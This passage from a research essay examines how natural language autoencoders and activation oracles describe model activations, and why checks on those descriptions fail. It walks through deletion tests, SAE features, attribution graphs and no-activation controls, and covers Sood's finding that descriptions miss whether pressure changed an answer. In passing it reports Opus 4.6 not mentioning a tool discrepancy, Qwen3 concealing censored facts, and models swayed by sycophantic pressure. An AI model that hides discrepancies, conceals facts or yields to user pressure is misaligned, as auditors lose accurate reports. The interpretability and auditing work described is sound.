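On average, deleting a true claim increases the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one. But deleting a false claim that is related to the text increases it more than deleting an unrelated false claim, and the results for single claims are noisy. For example, the mention of the *Sillok* indicates that the text is about Korean court records, so deleting it could well increase the error. Deleting a true claim may also have almost no effect if another claim repeats its content. Jungjong was a Joseon king, for instance, so his name already implies the dynasty.

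Repetition is easier to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the activations at the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims which recur across tokens are more likely to be true, a rule they use in their own audits. However, neighbouring activations share most of their context, so the ten descriptions are far from independent. For example, if each activation encodes only "Korean historical records", the decoder may guess the *Sillok* every time.

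Another check is to compare the description with the SAE features active at the same token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found strong agreement overall, but features tend to be broader than the claims, so a feature for Korean history would fit all three claims in the example, including the false one.

Tracing the effects of features supports a description much better than finding a feature whose label matches it. In another case, a faulty tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributes to an output, showed that features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model read the problem. It also showed that this early answer contributed more to the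 output than the tool's result did.

Steering with an edited description would not expose the error either. If someone changed the *Sillok* to the *Samguk Sagi*, a chronicle of earlier Korean kingdoms, in the description and the target then wrote about that chronicle, this would only show that the reconstructor had produced a vector for it.

Generating new texts is a good way to check descriptions of SAE features. Texts written to fit the trained mapping's three descriptions of the event-listener feature activated it 98% to 100% of the time. But an activation from the Korean text has no single feature to test. One could compare it with activations from new texts about the *Sillok*, but almost any text on Korean history might match well.

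Finally, one can replace or remove the vector. A zero vector shows the decoder's default description, a random vector shows whether it invents content for meaningless input, and an activation from another text shows whether the claim depends on the original activation. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), the workshop version of Jakkli and colleagues' work, recommends running every oracle without activations as a standard check. In one experiment, the oracle had to reveal facts that Qwen3 tends to conceal about topics censored in China. It often revealed them more readily without activations, so its answers were not evidence of what Qwen3 was concealing.

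The claim about the *Sillok* would probably pass these controls too, because it would disappear when the activation no longer encoded Korean records. Apart from searching the text, the checks are best at catching claims unrelated to the activation, and are much weaker against sensible guesses based on something it does encode. Searching the text doesn't help with claims about a model's motives, so a description of those motives could pass every available check and still be a guess.

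### Influence without its effect

A description can also mislead by leaving out the fact an auditor needs. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed the outcome*, Sood asked two models survey questions with and without pressure, such as a user's stated opinion. Sood counted a trial as swayed if the model switched to the option it was being pressured to choose. Sood then trained a simple classifier on the words of the NLA descriptions.

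The classifier recovered the direction of the pressure with an AUROC of 0.814 and the model's answer with an AUROC of 0.992. It was much worse at detecting whether the pressure had changed the answer.

| Kind of pressure | From the description | From the answer alone | From the activation, with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented person's opinion | 0.601 | 0.616 | 0.683 |
| A claim that most people chose an option | 0.577 | 0.579 | 0.859 |

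The descriptions add nothing to what the answer already reveals, although the activations contain more information. An auditor who reads that the user favours option C and that the model is about to choose C might infer that the user persuaded the model, but the description doesn't rule out that the model would have chosen C anyway.

Sood suspects that reconstruction training never rewards descriptions for saying whether the pressure worked. To test this, Sood added a sentence stating the outcome to each description. A true sentence helped the reconstructor no more than a false one. This fits the explanation, but the test used a separate set of questions about sycophancy, where the classifier had recovered the outcome fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.829 to 0.920. That set has only 32 distinct claims, so the higher scores may come from repeated wording. Repeating the reconstruction test on the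 survey questions, where the information is missing, would be a better test.

The same study raises doubts about using language models as judges, which most of the rates of vagueness and invention depend on. The judge had to pick which of two descriptions came from the swayed trial. It did well when a sentence named the influence, but much worse when the signal was subtle. Sood also planted an unusual word in every swayed description, and the judge was right only 43.0% of the time for one NLA and 70.5% for the other. This test may be too harsh, because a judge cannot tell from a single pair that the word marks the swayed trial. But Bauer and colleagues also had trouble when they tried to train oracles with a judge's ratings, because the judge could not reliably separate good answers from bad ones even with an explicit rubric.

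### The missing comparison

No study appears to have measured invented content in frozen and fine-tuned decoders on the same activations. The closest evidence comes from Pepper and colleagues, whose LoRA decoder's descriptions of SAE features scored three points higher than the frozen decoder's. If the extra capacity had caused much more invention, the LoRA decoder should have scored lower. But the test features resembled the training features, so associations learned in training would usually have helped. Those associations would do more harm on unfamiliar activations.

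The experiment outlined earlier for comparing accuracy could fill this gap if it also used random vectors and counted specific claims as well as false ones. Both counts are needed because a decoder that makes only two claims, both true, has a lower error rate than one that makes ten claims, four of them false, even though the second makes six true claims. When Bauer and colleagues added training data that encouraged more specific answers, their decoder at first invented more, and only later changes reduced the invention.

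The training data could also include meaningless vectors with "nothing recognisable" as the correct answer. A fine-tuned decoder might have an advantage here, because it has more capacity to learn when to decline. A frozen decoder with a single scale and bias would have to rely on whatever ability the original model has to recognise meaningless input.
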